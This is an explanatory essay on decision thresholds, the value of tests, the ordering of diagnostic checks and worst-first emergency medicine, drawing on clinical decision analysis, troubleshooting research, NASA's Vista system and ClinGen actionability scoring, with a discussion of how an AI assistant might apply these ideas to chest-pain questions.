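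People call a possibility "actionable" when acting on it would avert harm, when checking it could change what they do next, or when waiting would make things worse. These criteria can produce different orderings. In the chest-pain example, prompt action averts more expected harm for embolism (0.0072) than for dissection (0.0060) or coronary syndrome (0.0054), but dissection can still be the first thing to check.

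### How likely is likely enough?

Most treatments do some harm to people who don't need them. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the condition, compared with leaving that person untreated, and let H be the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. If the probability of the condition is p, treatment does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Solving for p gives the action threshold:

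p* = H / (H + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit this result to a 1975 paper by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. If the benefit is 10 units and the harm is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Among 100 patients with a 5% probability of the condition, treating everyone would gain 5 × 10 = 50 units and lose 95 × 1 = 95. At 15%, it would gain 150 and lose 85.

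Each possibility has its own probability threshold for treatment, so the most likely item on a list may not be the one that justifies treatment. For example, a condition with a 4% probability and a 1% threshold warrants treatment, while one with an 18% probability and a 25% threshold does not.

The threshold also depends on what the probability refers to. Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of a blood thinner in people who had already had a dangerous clot. Another clot formed in 7.1% of those on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%, but the drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worthwhile when the risk of another clot is above 0.048 / 0.812 = 5.9%. The original formula gives an implausible threshold of 83% for the same data because it counts the new clot twice, as the disease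 and as the harm the disease causes. An adviser listing what might go wrong with a plan could make the same mistake, since the listed items are often the bad outcomes themselves.

### When a check is worth doing

Doctors can often test before they treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that having a test available replaces the single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. If it is between them, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

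Suppose a test detects the condition in a share s of the people who have it, gives a false alarm in a share f of those who don't, and does harm T to everyone who takes it. Testing is better than doing nothing when

p × s × B > (1 − p) × f × H + T,

and better than treating everyone when

(1 − p) × (1 − f) × H > p × (1 − s) × B + T.

With B = 10 and H = 1 as before, s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and T = 0.05, testing is the best choice when the probability is between about 1.6% and 45%. A 4% chance of dissection would therefore be too low to justify treatment but high enough to justify a test.

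A test can be worthwhile only if some result would change what the doctor does. If a test for the same condition were free, harmless and perfectly accurate, its value below the 9% action threshold would be p × B, because it would find people who would otherwise go untreated. Above the threshold, its value would be (1 − p) × H, because it would spare people a treatment they don't need. The test would be worth 0.4 units at a probability of 4%, 0.9 at 9%, 0.5 at 50% and only 0.05 at 95%. Testing is most valuable for possibilities near the action threshold, which are often well down a list ordered by probability.

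Emergency doctors use very low testing thresholds for two of the serious causes in the chest-pain table. For embolism, *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* reports a threshold of 1.8%, calculated with Pauker and Kassirer's method. Below that probability, doctors shouldn't order the usual blood test, because a positive result would lead to a scan that does more harm than good on average. Doctors can identify many low-risk patients with a checklist of eight criteria, such as being under 50 and having a normal pulse. In the original study, 1.4% of the patients who met all eight had an embolism. The uncertainty range of 0.5% to 3% included the threshold, so that study alone couldn't show that these patients' risk is below it.

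For acute aortic syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes dissection, the figure comes from doctors' opinions. *Evaluation of the Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Risk Prediction Tool* cites a survey in which emergency physicians thought it most appropriate not to investigate further when the risk was below 1%. The chest-pain patient's probabilities, 8% for embolism and 4% for dissection, are well above both figures.

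When there are many possible checks, software can compare how useful they would be. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. It listed the diseases by likelihood and, on request, recommended what to look for next. For each feature the pathologist could examine, Pathfinder considered every possible finding, worked out the best diagnosis after that finding, and calculated how much better it would be than the current best diagnosis. It averaged these gains, weighted by the probability of each finding, and subtracted the cost of examining the feature. It put the feature with the highest net value first.

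Pathfinder evaluated only one check at a time, because the number of possible sequences was enormous. It could therefore fail to recommend two checks that were useless separately but valuable together. Its designers knew this but thought it seldom mattered in practice.

### Which check to do first

Suppose a mechanic knows that exactly one part of an engine is faulty and can check each part conclusively, one at a time. The mechanic may waste time on a slow check by considering only probability, or on an unlikely fault by considering only speed. On average, the mechanic finds the fault soonest by dividing each part's probability of being faulty by the time it takes to check, then checking the parts from the highest result to the lowest. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Lín, 2013) traces this rule to work by Smith in 1956 and Bellman in 1957.

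Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, a paper first presented in 1988, prove the rule by swapping neighbors. Take any order in which part 1 comes immediately before part 2. Their probabilities of being faulty are p₁ and p₂, and their checks cost c₁ and c₂. Let R be the probability that the earlier checks have not found the fault. The mechanic then checks part 1 with probability R, and goes on to part 2 only if part 1 is sound, which has probability R − p₁. The expected cost of the two checks is

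R × c₁ + (R − p₁) × c₂.

If the mechanic swaps them, it becomes

R × c₂ + (R − p₂) × c₁.

The first cost minus the second is p₂ × c₁ − p₁ × c₂, so part 1 should come first when p₁/c₁ is greater than p₂/c₂. Swapping the two parts doesn't affect the expected cost of any other check, because the mechanic is just as likely to reach each of them. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighboring pair the wrong way round. Swapping that pair lowers the expected cost, so the order with the lowest expected cost must follow the rule.

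Kalagnanam and Henrion compared this rule with the habits of two motorcycle mechanics. For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic's order was the idle-speed adjustment (26% likely, 15 minutes to check), a clogged jet (11%, 30 minutes), an air leak (53%, 15 minutes) and excess fuel from a pump (11%, 30 minutes), with an expected time of 50 minutes. The rule puts the air leak first and the idle adjustment second, which cuts the expected time to 32 minutes. Across five symptoms and both mechanics, the average saving was 14%.

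Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated these times from the mechanics' own estimates instead of timing repairs, so the rule couldn't have done worse than the mechanics. They found that experts can give reasonable estimates and still not use them efficiently. The rule kept its advantage even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5. This margin matters because the mechanics disagreed even about which faults were more common, perhaps because dealerships see newer motorcycles than independent garages do. One mechanic accepted the new order after hearing the explanation, but the other rejected it, preferring to follow the chain of causes through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion also suspected that the mechanics' habits might be better for their income than for the customer's time.

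### When harm builds up during the wait

A slow check often harms a patient mainly by delaying treatment. For each possible cause, let c be the number of minutes its check takes, and let w be the expected harm from each minute of delay, weighted by the probability that the patient has that cause. If the doctor checks cause 2 before cause 1, treatment for cause 1 starts c₂ minutes later and treatment for cause 2 starts c₁ minutes earlier. Cause 1 should therefore come first if w₁ × c₂ > w₂ × c₁, or equivalently if w₁/c₁ > w₂/c₂. This is the same rule as before, with w in place of probability.

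Suppose the checks for coronary syndrome, embolism and dissection take 60, 40 and 30 minutes. Each check is conclusive, only one can run at a time, and treatment starts as soon as a check finds the cause. Suppose also that, for all three causes, the harm that prompt action could prevent becomes unpreventable at a steady rate over ten hours. The harm added by a given delay is then proportional to the harm that prompt action could prevent.

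| Possible cause | Minutes to check | Probability per minute | Averted harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary syndrome | 60 | 0.0030 | 0.00009 |
| Embolism | 40 | 0.0020 | 0.00018 |
| Dissection | 30 | 0.0013 | 0.00020 |

Checking for coronary syndrome first and dissection last would find the cause fastest, but the reverse order would minimize harm. Among 1,000 such patients, delays would cause about 3.0 deaths or cardiac arrests with the first order and 2.3 with the second. Swapping dissection and embolism in the second order would change the total by only 0.04, and embolism would go first if the check for dissection took more than 33 minutes.

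Splitting a check into stages can also change the order. If the first ten minutes of the coronary check were a test that found 40% of cases, that stage alone would score 0.0054 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.00022 and come before the check for dissection. This helps explain why a quick electrocardiogram can come first even though a full investigation of the heart is slow.

Harm may not build up steadily. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, work first presented in 1991, measured the cost of delay in *micromorts*, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. They asked what risk of death someone would accept for an instant cure instead of treatment at a given time. If the answer is higher for later treatment, the difference is the cost of the delay. They summarized the answers with two simple formulas for the value u of treatment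 after a delay t:

u(t) = u(0) − c × t, or u(t) = u(0) × e^(−k × t)

The first formula subtracts the same amount, c, for each minute, while the second subtracts the same proportion of the remaining value, so its early minutes reduce the value most.

Horvitz and Seiver also consider deadlines, where waiting does little harm until a certain moment and a great deal after it. The ratio rule doesn't work for these. Suppose embolism becomes untreatable after 45 minutes. If the doctor checks for dissection first, the embolism result arrives after 70 minutes and all 0.0072 of the preventable harm occurs. Checking for embolism first delays the dissection result by 40 minutes, which adds only 0.0004 of harm.

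Delay can also make a treatment no longer worth giving. If waiting halves the benefit B from 10 to 5 while H stays at 1, the action threshold rises from 9% to 17%, so a patient with a 12% probability of disease should be treated now but not after the delay. The right advice may therefore change while an adviser spends a long time refining its probabilities.

Horvitz and Rutledge built a system called Protos to decide when to stop calculating. In one example, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem, which required dangerous treatment, or a minor reaction. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the dangerous treatment. When the researchers treated delay as less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds and made the same recommendation with more certainty.

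The calculation is easier when each kind of problem has a constant cost per hour. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes software from the late 1990s that ranked email this way. The software estimated the probability that a message belonged to each of several urgency classes, multiplied each probability by that class's hourly cost of delay, and added the results. If a message has a 10% chance of being an emergency that costs $60 an hour and a 90% chance of being routine, at $1 an hour, its expected cost of delay is $6.90 an hour. The message is probably routine, but it ranks above one that is certain to cost $5 an hour. To decide whether to alert the user, the software compared the benefit of reading the message sooner with the cost of interrupting whatever the user was doing, so a high-ranking message didn't always trigger an alert.

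### When sorting by a ratio fails

According to Lín, sorting repairs by probability and cost is certain to give the best order if there is exactly one fault, each repair addresses only one fault, costs don't depend on the order, and there are no questions, meaning tests that provide information without fixing anything.

The single-fault assumption is the easiest to relax. If several faults can occur independently, other methods still find the best order efficiently. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Computing the Optimal Repair Strategy in a System*, for example, gives a condition for ordering neighboring repairs that reduces to Kalagnanam and Henrion's rule when there is only one fault. The problem becomes much harder when one fault makes another more likely.

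Ordering also becomes harder when one check covers several causes, as a scan for both embolism and dissection does. The adviser then needs to rank the checks instead of the causes. A 45-minute scan scores (0.0072 + 0.0060) / 45 = 0.00029, so it comes before the coronary check.

Even after this change, choosing the check with the best score at each step doesn't always give the fastest order. Suppose ten faults are equally likely and every check takes the same time. Checks A and B cover five different faults each, while check C covers three of A's faults and three of B's. Check C has the best score, but starting with it leaves two faults that only A can find and two that only B can find, so finding the fault takes an average of 1.6 checks, compared with 1.5 using only A and B. Lín shows that the average time this step-by-step method takes is never more than four times the lowest possible, and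 that no efficient method can guarantee a better factor unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a concern for a machine with hundreds of parts, but five checks have only 120 possible orders, so software can compare them all.

When checks share preparation, their total cost depends on the order. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) considers repairs in which a mechanic has to open part of a machine before working on anything inside it. Once that part is open, it may be worth checking for an unlikely fault that wouldn't have justified opening it. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) considers tests that cost less to run as a batch than separately.

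Order matters least when checks can run at the same time. If all three chest-pain checks started together, the results would arrive after 30, 40 and 60 minutes, and delays would cause about 1.3 deaths or cardiac arrests per 1,000 patients instead of 2.3. But some patients would have checks that an earlier result would have made unnecessary.

### How Vista decided what engineers should see

Vista, the system for Space Shuttle engineers at NASA's Mission Control, used several of these measures together. Its users monitored the engines that moved the Shuttle between orbits and brought it back to Earth. Their earlier screen showed readings for two large engines and three banks of small thrusters all at once, and users could call up more screens. Horvitz and Barry explain that this display was especially burdensome for trainees when they had to decide quickly.

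Vista first converted each sensor reading into a category such as low, normal or high. It entered these into a *Bayesian network*, a model of how faults and readings affect one another's probabilities. The model included sensor failures, since a strange reading might mean only that a sensor was broken. The network produced a probability for every possible fault, which Vista used for the ranked list.

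To rank actions by expected utility, Vista also needed a value for each action under each possible fault. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, lists four possible actions: continuing to fire the engine, stopping, and switching to one of two backup arrangements. The values came from a survey of all the flight controllers who monitored these engine firings. Engineers could also enter whether a firing was critical and what backup engines could do, which changed the values. Vista could therefore recommend different actions for the same fault depending on the circumstances, but the engineer made the final decision.

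The first version, Vista-I, used the expected cost of delay to decide which faults engineers should review first. Horvitz and Seiver define this as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action after the delay:

max over A of Σ p(H) × u(A, H, now) − max over A of Σ p(H) × u(A, H, later)

Here p(H) is the probability of state H, and u is the value of taking action A in that state. Delaying work on a likely fault loses little value if the fault would be just as easy to fix in an hour. The researchers also tried showing engineers how quickly the best available action was losing value, as a measure of the situation's overall urgency.

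Vista's designers also had to decide how much detail to show. Horvitz and Barry proposed the *expected value of revealed information*, which measures how much an extra piece of data would improve the engineer's decision. The software, which has all the data, works out which action would look best given only the data the engineer can see, and which would look best if the extra item were added. It then evaluates both actions using all the data. The value of revealing the item is the difference between the two results.

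Suppose that continuing to fire the engine is worth 100 if the engine is healthy and 0 if it is faulty, while stopping is worth 60 if it is healthy and 80 if it is faulty. Given the visible data, the chance of a fault is 10%, so continuing has the higher expected value, 90 against 62. A temperature trend, the only data not shown, raises the chance to 60%. Continuing is then worth 40 and stopping 72, so revealing the trend is worth 32. If the trend had raised the chance only to 20%, continuing would still be best and revealing the trend would be worth nothing. Reading the trend also takes time, so Horvitz and Barry subtract the loss caused by the delay.

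This measure assumes that the engineer will reason as well as the software's model. For less experienced users, Horvitz and Barry proposed predicting what the person would do with the information. They asked expert trainers to simplify the full model by removing the subtler connections that trainees tend to miss. The simplified models could predict trainees' beliefs, but predicting their actions was harder, because people don't always choose the action with the highest expected value.

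By the time of their paper, a prototype of the next version used the value of revealed information to highlight important data in color. The display also kept each engine's data in the same place while changing the amount of detail, so that engineers could find it quickly. An AI adviser that reorders its list after every new fact doesn't keep items in place this way. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the system, but a comparison of decisions made with and without it would be stronger evidence.

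### Scoring what can be done about a genetic finding

Genetic tests often reveal risks unrelated to the reason for the test. To help decide which of these matter, experts at the Clinical Genome Resource, or ClinGen, score each pairing of a bad outcome with something that could be done about it. There are four components, each worth 0 to 3 points. *Objective Evaluation of Clinical Actionability for Genes Involved in Myopathies* describes the two ends of each scale:

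| Component | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Minimal effect on health | Sudden or inevitable death |
| Likelihood | Below 1%, or unknown | Above 40% |
| Effectiveness of the intervention | Ineffective, or none exists | Highly effective |
| Nature of the intervention | High risk, hard to accept, or none exists | Low risk and acceptable |

Letters beside the scores for likelihood and effectiveness show the quality of the evidence. *Secondary findings in a large Pakistani cohort tested with whole genome sequencing* uses a similar key, with letters from A for substantial evidence to D for poor evidence, and N for expert opinion or evidence not collected systematically.

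ClinGen scored malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to certain anesthetics. Avoiding those anesthetics scored 2 for severity, 3C for likelihood, 3B for effectiveness and 3 for the nature of the intervention, for a total of 11CB. Being aware of high-risk situations scored 0D for effectiveness and the same on everything else, for a total of 8CD. Actionability therefore depends on both the danger and the response, so a list that names only the danger leaves out the response, which the reader also needs.

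The total has the same weakness as other arithmetic on grades. *Establishing the Medical Actionability of Genomic Variants* gives the example of an inherited stomach cancer that doctors can't reliably detect early. Removing the stomach is the only effective way to reduce the risk, but it is such a burden that the total is only 8. Monitoring for womb cancer in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk, is less effective but also scores about 8. Awareness of malignant hyperthermia scores 8 with no points for effectiveness. If the grades were multiplied instead of added, a response with no points for effectiveness would score zero. ClinGen has since added an overall judgment that gives priority to effectiveness instead of relying on the sum. This is closer to the categories of response that security teams use for software flaws.

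The score also has no component for urgency. ClinGen gives the maximum score of 12 to monitoring the aorta in children with Marfan syndrome, which can dangerously weaken that artery. Monitoring continues for years, so a short delay may matter little. Someone who has the gene for malignant hyperthermia and is having an operation tomorrow should deal with the hyperthermia risk first, despite its lower score. *Developing an Actionability Framework for Population Genomic Screening* proposes a different set of seven components, including whether there is enough time to intervene after finding the condition.

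### Who decides what is actionable?

Experts can disagree about what counts as an action. ClinGen's definition excludes decisions about having children, according to *Dissecting in silico Mutation Prediction of Variants in African Genomes*. By contrast, *Reproductive Genetic Carrier Screening in Romania* counts reproductive options, along with treatment and monitoring. A couple planning a pregnancy and a retired person could reasonably want different lists from the same genetic result.

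*Actionability of commercial laboratory sequencing panels for newborn screening* describes a clinical trial of genetic sequencing in newborns that let parents make some of the decisions about disclosure. Highly actionable childhood conditions were eligible for disclosure, and parents could decide whether to learn about less actionable childhood conditions and highly actionable adult ones. The trial did not disclose adult conditions with low actionability, even if parents would have wanted the information for planning.

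People's values also affect the threshold for acting. In the blood-thinner example, Djulbegovic and colleagues found that the threshold falls from 5.9% to 0.3% for someone who considers a clot 22 times as bad as a bleed. Two patients with the same 3% risk of a clot could therefore sensibly make different decisions about taking the drug.

Heckerman and colleagues encountered this problem with Pathfinder. Its best diagnosis could change significantly when they replaced one patient's values with another's, so they didn't let the program recommend a diagnosis. Its advice on what to examine next changed much less. In an informal test, this advice was often similar even with crude values that distinguished only between benign and malignant diseases. If this holds more widely, an adviser can use typical values to suggest what to check, but needs to know more about the person before recommending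 a treatment.

Access to treatment can also affect averted harm and the harm caused by delay differently. Suppose the chest-pain patient lives five hours from the nearest surgeon who can repair a dissection. If the preventable harm falls steadily to zero over ten hours, the journey halves the harm surgery can avert, from 0.0060 to 0.0030, and dissection drops below coronary syndrome in actionability order. But each further minute of delay does as much harm as before. The distance is a reason to leave sooner, yet a patient who saw dissection at the bottom of the list might leave later.

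An adviser's guess about what someone can afford or reach can be self-fulfilling. If the adviser moves a scan down the list because the patient seems unlikely to have insurance, the patient may never look for a hospital that would do it for free. It is safer to ask about money and distance, or to say which action determined each item's position and what that action requires, so that the patient can correct a wrong assumption.

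## Putting the worst possibility first in emergency medicine

Emergency doctors seldom calculate thresholds or ratios at the bedside. Croskerry (2002), in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, explains that they may be responsible for ten patients at once and use mental shortcuts to cope. One of the most typical is "rule out worst-case scenario", another name for worst-first practice. For most complaints, the doctor remembers about five dangerous diagnoses and excludes them before sending the patient home.

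### From the complaint to the likely cause

The doctor starts from the complaint and lists the conditions that could kill the patient or cause the loss of a limb or sight. *Developing a Case-Specific Differential Diagnosis* (2008), a chapter for medical students from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM), gives the example of a 71-year-old man with pain in his right side. The doctor must first consider an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst, even though a kidney stone may be much more likely. According to *How EM Experts Think Part 2* (Helman and Helman, 2025), a summary of advice from experienced emergency doctors, anyone with an unexplained severe headache needs an eye-pressure measurement, because the cause could be a sudden form of glaucoma that can blind.

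The doctor then tries to exclude each condition on the list, first with questions and a physical examination, then with tests for the conditions that remain plausible. The doctor pursues the likely cause only after this. According to SAEM, emergency doctors may never reach a final diagnosis, but they can at least exclude life-threatening conditions.

Doctors don't all remember the same list. Croskerry's five diagnoses for chest pain are unstable angina, heart attack, dissection, tension pneumothorax and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). The list omits embolism, which many doctors would include. iEM Student's *An upside-down cake*, a teaching article, advises students to choose "common killers" and leave out exotic diseases they will almost certainly never see.

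Excluding a condition means showing that it is improbable enough to stop looking for it. Suppose the doctor gives the chest-pain patient, who has a 4% probability of dissection, a D-dimer test, which measures fragments of broken-down blood clots. *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome* (Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues, 2024) uses figures from a meta-analysis in which the result is high in 96.4% of people with an acute aortic syndrome and normal in 56.6% of people without one. Among 1,000 patients like this one, one or two of the 40 with a dissection would get a normal result, and so would about 543 of the 960 without one. A normal result therefore lowers the probability to about 0.3%, which is below the 1% at which emergency physicians say they would stop investigating. A high result raises it only to about 8.5%, and the patient then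 needs a scan.

### Why start with the worst?

Koyfman and Long (2025), in *Pediatric Emergency Medicine Approach*, contrast worst-first practice with the usual medical school teaching, which puts the most likely conditions first. Emergency doctors have little time and no established relationship with the patient, and they must consider immediate threats to life.

The full argument has five premises. The first is that enough patients are dangerously ill to make the search worthwhile. *Invasive Coronary Angiography after Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* reports that 10.4% of 20,131 chest-pain visits to Western Australian hospitals ended with a diagnosis of coronary syndrome. Some dangerous diseases also worsen within hours, so the doctor can't wait to see how the illness develops. And the doctor may never see the patient again, whereas a family doctor can arrange another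 appointment.

Early treatment must also improve the outcome. For the more dangerous type of aortic syndrome, Thokala and colleagues estimate that 80% of patients survive for two months if doctors identify it at the first visit and operate, compared with 50% if they miss it. Finally, one error must be much more harmful than the other. A missed dissection can kill, while an unnecessary scan usually means a few hours, some expense and a small dose of radiation.

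If this is true, a doctor who checks for dangerous causes first will sometimes take longer to identify a harmless cause, but will less often find a deadly one too late to treat it. Koyfman and Long (2025), in *Emergency Medicine Decision-Making*, write that emergency medicine "plays not to lose", while most other specialties play to win by finding the diagnosis. They accept that doctors will still miss some deadly diseases that develop slowly or have unusual symptoms.

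### Does the argument hold for an assistant answering someone at home?

Serious disease is usually rarer outside hospitals, though the difference may be small for some complaints. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) puts coronary syndrome at about 5% of acute chest pain seen by family doctors, and the American Heart Association's figure for emergency departments is also about 5%. The share is probably lower among people who type a question into an AI assistant, since many of them wouldn't have called a doctor.

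An assistant can ask twenty questions without keeping other patients waiting, but a dissection is just as urgent at home as in a hospital. The assistant often knows nothing about the person's medical history and can't make sure they follow its advice. However, the person can resume the conversation at any hour if the pain changes, which is harder to do with an emergency doctor.

Early treatment helps only people who reach it, so the most useful thing an assistant can do is often to send someone to a hospital. A false alarm then means an extra hospital visit rather than an extra test. Harskamp and colleagues asked 313 Dutch family doctors about patients without typical symptoms of coronary syndrome. About 70% would accept a missed-diagnosis rate between 0.1% and 1%, and 75% would accept no more than 50 unnecessary referrals for each real case. If 5% of the people who ask an assistant about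 chest pain have coronary syndrome, sending all of them to a hospital causes 19 unnecessary visits per case, which is within the limit most of the doctors gave. If only 1% have it, sending all of them causes 99 unnecessary visits per case, which is above that limit.

The assistant's greatest disadvantage is that it can't finish ruling out the dangerous causes. A standard risk score for aortic dissection gives one point for a high-risk condition such as Marfan syndrome, one for high-risk pain, such as pain that is sudden or tearing, and one for a high-risk examination finding, such as a weak pulse in one limb. An assistant can ask about the conditions and the pain, but the last point requires an examination. If it copies the emergency doctor's list, it raises five frightening possibilities and rules out none of them. It is more useful for the assistant to ask questions that distinguish the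 causes before giving a list, and then explain which remaining dangers need an examination or test.

### How often do emergency departments miss dangerous conditions?

Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, studied 302,837 emergency hospital admissions of Americans aged 65 and over with one of ten dangerous conditions, such as heart attack, stroke, embolism or dissection. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. Some of those visits would have been unrelated, so they subtracted the rate of such visits among similar people before a random date. This left an estimated 3.2% of cases with a potential missed diagnosis. The rate was 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding inside the skull, 4.0% for embolism and 15.6% for spinal abscess, an infection that can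 press on the spinal cord.

Patients with an earlier visit were slightly more likely to die within 30 days of admission (15.7% against 14.9%). The study used insurance claims, which can't confirm that a doctor made a mistake, and it left out people who died before being admitted. Other estimates are less reliable. MDedge's *Emergency physicians take issue AHRQ errors report* describes a US government report which estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve an incorrect diagnosis. Emergency physicians objected that the report extrapolated from a few studies in other countries.

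*A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome is associated with ischaemic ECG* identified 98 acute aortic syndromes among 630,275 emergency visits in Sweden, or about one in 6,400. Doctors initially missed 16 of them, sending two of these patients home and admitting the other 14 without the right scan. The missed patients more often had electrocardiogram changes like those a heart attack produces (43% against 15%), and doctors were more likely to miss the aortic syndrome when they first suspected a heart attack. Because one dangerous diagnosis can hide another, doctors need to consider more than a single worst case.

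### What miss rate do doctors accept?

The American College of Emergency Physicians accepts a 1–2% risk of a major cardiac event in the 30 days after a doctor sends a patient home. In *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022) surveyed 126 people at an emergency medicine conference. Only 31% were comfortable with that range, and half would accept no more than 0.1%. The sample was small and self-selected, and the word "miss" may have made respondents more cautious. Major cardiac events are also often less serious than the term suggests. In one large study, 58% were procedures to restore blood flow, not deaths or heart attacks.

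These percentages have a different denominator from those of Lin and colleagues. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have coronary syndrome, and doctors send 700 home, including seven of the 100. Only 1% of the patients sent home have the disease, which meets the college's standard, but the doctors missed 7% of all cases. Anyone who sets a target for an AI adviser has to say which rate they mean.

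### What does it cost to look?

As doctors scan more people, they usually find disease in a smaller share of them. Prasad, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *Computed Tomographic Angiography and Yield for Gastrointestinal Bleeding in the Emergency Department*, studied blood-vessel scans done to look for bleeding in the gut. Between 2017 and 2023, these rose from 0.09% to 0.7% of all blood-vessel scans, while the share that found bleeding fell from 20.0% to 6.3%. *Pulmonary embolism diagnosis with D-dimer levels and computed tomography* cites 8% as the share of scans that find an embolism in North American emergency departments and reports 16.7% at a South African practice.

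A dangerous disease may justify many negative scans, so a low yield doesn't prove that doctors are scanning too much. Trends in deaths are more informative. According to *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia*, the rate of scans for embolism increased fivefold between 2003 and 2015 and hospital admissions for embolism rose by 37%, but the death rate barely changed. Many of the extra clots found may have been too small to do harm. Vigna (2022), in *Overdiagnosis in the Emergency Department*, explains that doctors scan to avoid missing a large clot, but lack the confidence to ignore a tiny one when a scan reveals it. The patient may then take a blood thinner, with its risk of bleeding, for no benefit.

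Dissection is a harder case because it is so rare and deadly. Thokala and colleagues modeled patients who came to emergency departments with symptoms that could indicate an aortic syndrome. Only 0.26% of them had one. The table applies their accuracy figures to 10,000 such patients, 26 of whom have the disease. The score in the table is the three-point one described above.

| Whom to scan | Scans | Cases found | Cases missed |
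|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 2 or 3 | 840 | 11 | 15 |
| Score of 2 or 3, or a score of 1 with a high D-dimer | 3,300 | 24 | 2 |
| Any score above 0, or a high D-dimer | 7,800 | 26 | Fewer than 1 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 26 | 0 |

Moving from the second rule to the third requires about 4,500 more scans and finds fewer than two more cases. With the model's survival figures, finding those cases would prevent about 0.4 deaths within two months. The model's assumption is that 0.15% of scans cause a cancer, so the additional scans would also cause about seven cancers. These would mostly appear many years later, and in the model, each one means a loss of only 0.12 years of healthy life, which is less than one year for all seven. Preventing 0.4 deaths among people with an average age of 63 would probably save more healthy life than that.

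The argument against the extra scans is therefore mainly about money and capacity. They would cost about £700,000, and even under the second rule a typical hospital would have to do three or four times as many of these scans as it does now. The model does not include the harm to other patients who wait longer while the scanner is busy, which many critics of worst-first practice worry about.

### The case against "what if"

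In *What if*, published in the BMJ in September 2025, emergency doctor Beardsell argues that the specialty is being broken by questions like "What if this headache is a brain hemorrhage?" and "What if this chest pain is a dissection?" Beardsell attributes many decisions to the fear of missing something rare and facing a complaint. A reply in the BMJ adds that young doctors learn to see a missed scan as a greater danger to their careers than failing to trust their own judgment.

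In *Emotional Analgesia and the Decline of Rational Decision Making in Emergency Medicine*, Stewart (2025) argues that doctors often order tests to relieve their own discomfort with uncertainty. The main example is C-reactive protein, a blood test for inflammation that gives a reassuringly precise number but rarely changes what doctors do next. Some departments order a standard set of tests for each complaint before anyone has estimated the probability of disease. Stewart wants to abolish these sets. Before ordering a nonspecific test, doctors would have to state the probability of disease and how the result would change treatment.

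Unnecessary tests can also slow down care for other patients. In *Deliberate clinical inertia*, Keijzers (2025) argues that patients waiting for results take up space and staff time, so ordering tests early to save time can make crowding worse. This is plausible, but Keijzers is still calling for a trial comparing usual care with assessment by a senior doctor before any tests. There is better evidence that doctors can safely do less in particular cases. One program Keijzers cites reduced orders for blood-clotting tests by 20% with no change in adverse events.

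Doctors can keep trying to rule out other causes even after they know the cause. *Stop hunting for zebras in Texas* (Jha, 2014) describes a patient with bleeding around the brain after a blow from a baseball bat. The neurosurgeon still wanted another scan to rule out an aneurysm.

This approach can frustrate patients, who come to find out what they have and often leave knowing only what has been ruled out. In the Western Australian study of chest pain, the final diagnosis for 47.9% of visits was simply "chest pain". McDevitt-Petrovic, Kirby and Shevlin (2017), in *The prevalence of non-cardiac chest pain (NCCP) using emergency department (ED) data*, found that 58.7% of chest-pain visits to a hospital in Northern Ireland ended with a diagnosis of anxiety, panic or pain of unknown cause. According to the iEM Student article, a doctor who concentrates on excluding the worst can lose a patient's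 trust, especially if the patient has never heard of the disease in question. SAEM concedes that the method can also delay or miss the diagnosis of less serious conditions.

### What defenders reply

Defenders say that negative tests are a normal part of finding rare diseases. In First10EM's *Are you a perfect diagnostician*, an emergency doctor is content with 20 negative scans, or perhaps many more, for each aortic dissection found, and expects to miss cases if he does fewer. In the UK data that Thokala and colleagues use, 2.95% of scanned patients had an aortic syndrome, or about 33 negative scans for each positive one.

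They also point out that worst-first practice can include probability cutoffs. Helman and Helman recommend testing for a dangerous condition if its probability is 10% or more, not testing if it is 2% or less, and discussing it with the patient if it is in between. Under this rule, the doctor should test the chest-pain patient for coronary syndrome (18%) and discuss embolism (8%) and dissection (4%) with them. Stewart's proposal is similar, so critics and defenders disagree more about how often doctors follow the method than about the method itself.

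However, the 2% figure comes from research on embolism, and other diseases have different action thresholds. Thokala and colleagues calculate that the second rule in the table is worth its cost if a health system will pay £30,000 for a year of healthy life. Yet the people scanned under that rule have an average probability of having the disease of only 0.7%. Strictly applying the 2% cutoff would mean scanning far fewer of them.

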